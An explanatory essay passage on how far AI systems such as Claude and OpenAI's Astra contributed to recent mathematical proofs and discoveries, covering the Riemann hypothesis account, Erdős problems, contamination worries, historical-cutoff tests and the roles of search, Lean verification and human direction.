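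One such argument depends on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 6 has at most six zeros, counting repeats. The polynomial (x − 1)³(x − 2)³ has degree 6 but only two different zeros, because each counts three times. More generally, if a polynomial of degree D has a zero that counts M times at every solution of some equation, the equation has at most D/M solutions, so a large M gives a tight limit. But whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

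In a note quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude then supplied a long chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in the chain has the same role as multiplicity does for polynomials.

| World of polynomials | World of whole numbers |
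|---|---|
| Polynomials that can't be factored | Prime numbers |
| The equivalent hypothesis, proved long ago | The Riemann hypothesis |
| A zero that counts many times | A chain of theta lifts |

In Gentner's terms, the objects in the last row have little in common but have the same relation to the rest of the argument. If Alpöge's account is right, this is a clear case of structural analogy, and Claude found the missing match. People had already found the rest of the analogy between the two worlds, which is decades old, and Alpöge chose where to look for the missing match.

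The evidence for this account is much weaker than the evidence that the hypothesis is true. It comes from an Anthropic employee who, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), acknowledges that he has only a limited mastery of some of the mathematics and that some of his descriptions may need correction. No outside expert has yet explained the whole argument. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which is consistent with a very large synthesis.

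In March, Tao had said that people prize such problems partly because solving one should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

### Discoveries outside mathematics

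In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the scientists supplied at least part of the discovery, though Claude may still have contributed something they had missed. To find out, an outsider would need to compare what the group told Claude with Claude's responses.

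OpenAI faces a similar complaint about Navier-Stokes. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who were also working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Tao's worry about contamination therefore extends to unpublished work, which can reach a model through a conversation.

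In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that carrying out experiments and reaching a conclusion that experts accept are separate abilities, and that the second is harder for current systems.

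### Could a model trained on old text find relativity?

Researchers have proposed a more direct test of whether a model can find a new law. They would train it only on text from before a known discovery, then see whether it makes the discovery itself. For general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, the training text might stop in 1911. Physicists knew by then that Mercury's orbit was drifting slightly faster than Newton's law predicts, so the model could check its theory against a real observation.

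A success would be impressive, but only if the test kept out later knowledge. A scanned book from 1905 may contain a modern introduction, and a library may have the wrong date for a later edition. If developers use a present-day model to teach the one trained on old texts to hold a conversation, they may also pass on present-day knowledge. The wording of the question can give away part of the answer too. Asking whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time supplies a central idea of Einstein's theory. Even asking how gravity fits with special relativity points the model to a problem worth working on.

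A failure would be equally hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, and it includes no modern code or worked solutions. A model trained on it would probably be bad at reasoning in general, so we would learn little about a larger model from its failure. The experiment on planetary orbits has the same limitation.

Open problems avoid most of these difficulties, because the cut-off date is in the present. Epoch AI reports that the latest published training cut-off of any model it has tested on the Erdős set is June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. The models can therefore use everything people know, and their training data can't contain leaked solutions. But solving an Erdős problem means proving a statement that someone has already written down, while Einstein had to work out what the statement should be.

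### Search, checking and human direction

These results came partly from search, meaning many attempts and a lot of computation. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in only one attempt out of three, so a single attempt could easily have missed them. Each of OpenAI's October results used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI tried 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, so if the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the cost per published group was nearly eleven times higher. But search doesn't fully explain the results, since four other models had the same budget as Astra on the Erdős problems and solved none of them.

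Checking tools make the search worthwhile. Lean, for example, can pick out a correct proof from any number of failed attempts. Most sciences have no comparable tool, which may be one reason the results in mathematics are so much stronger than those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

Having to write a proof in Lean can also hold a model back. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version had to prove a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite. A model may therefore find the right argument for an Erdős problem but run out of money while writing it in Lean.

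The amount of human direction varies widely. Bloom chose the Erdős problems that Astra attempted, but nobody guided Astra during the attempts. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. Most of OpenAI's October results each came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article that Torres summarises, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them.

Choosing the question can be a large part of the work. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that after OpenAI announced in August that its model had proved the existence of "nonsofic groups", GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable also proved it in an ordinary chat window. Apparently they could have done so earlier if someone had asked. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them. Models may be starting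 to come up with the questions too. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the October questions, and suspect that the model posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked.

People have also supplied some of the concepts after a model found a proof. Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model Astra used a sequence of matrices to show that no fraction works. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural.

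No expert has yet said that any of these proofs contains a new concept comparable to Einstein's. The 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis may contain one, but no one will know until someone reads them or a much shorter version.
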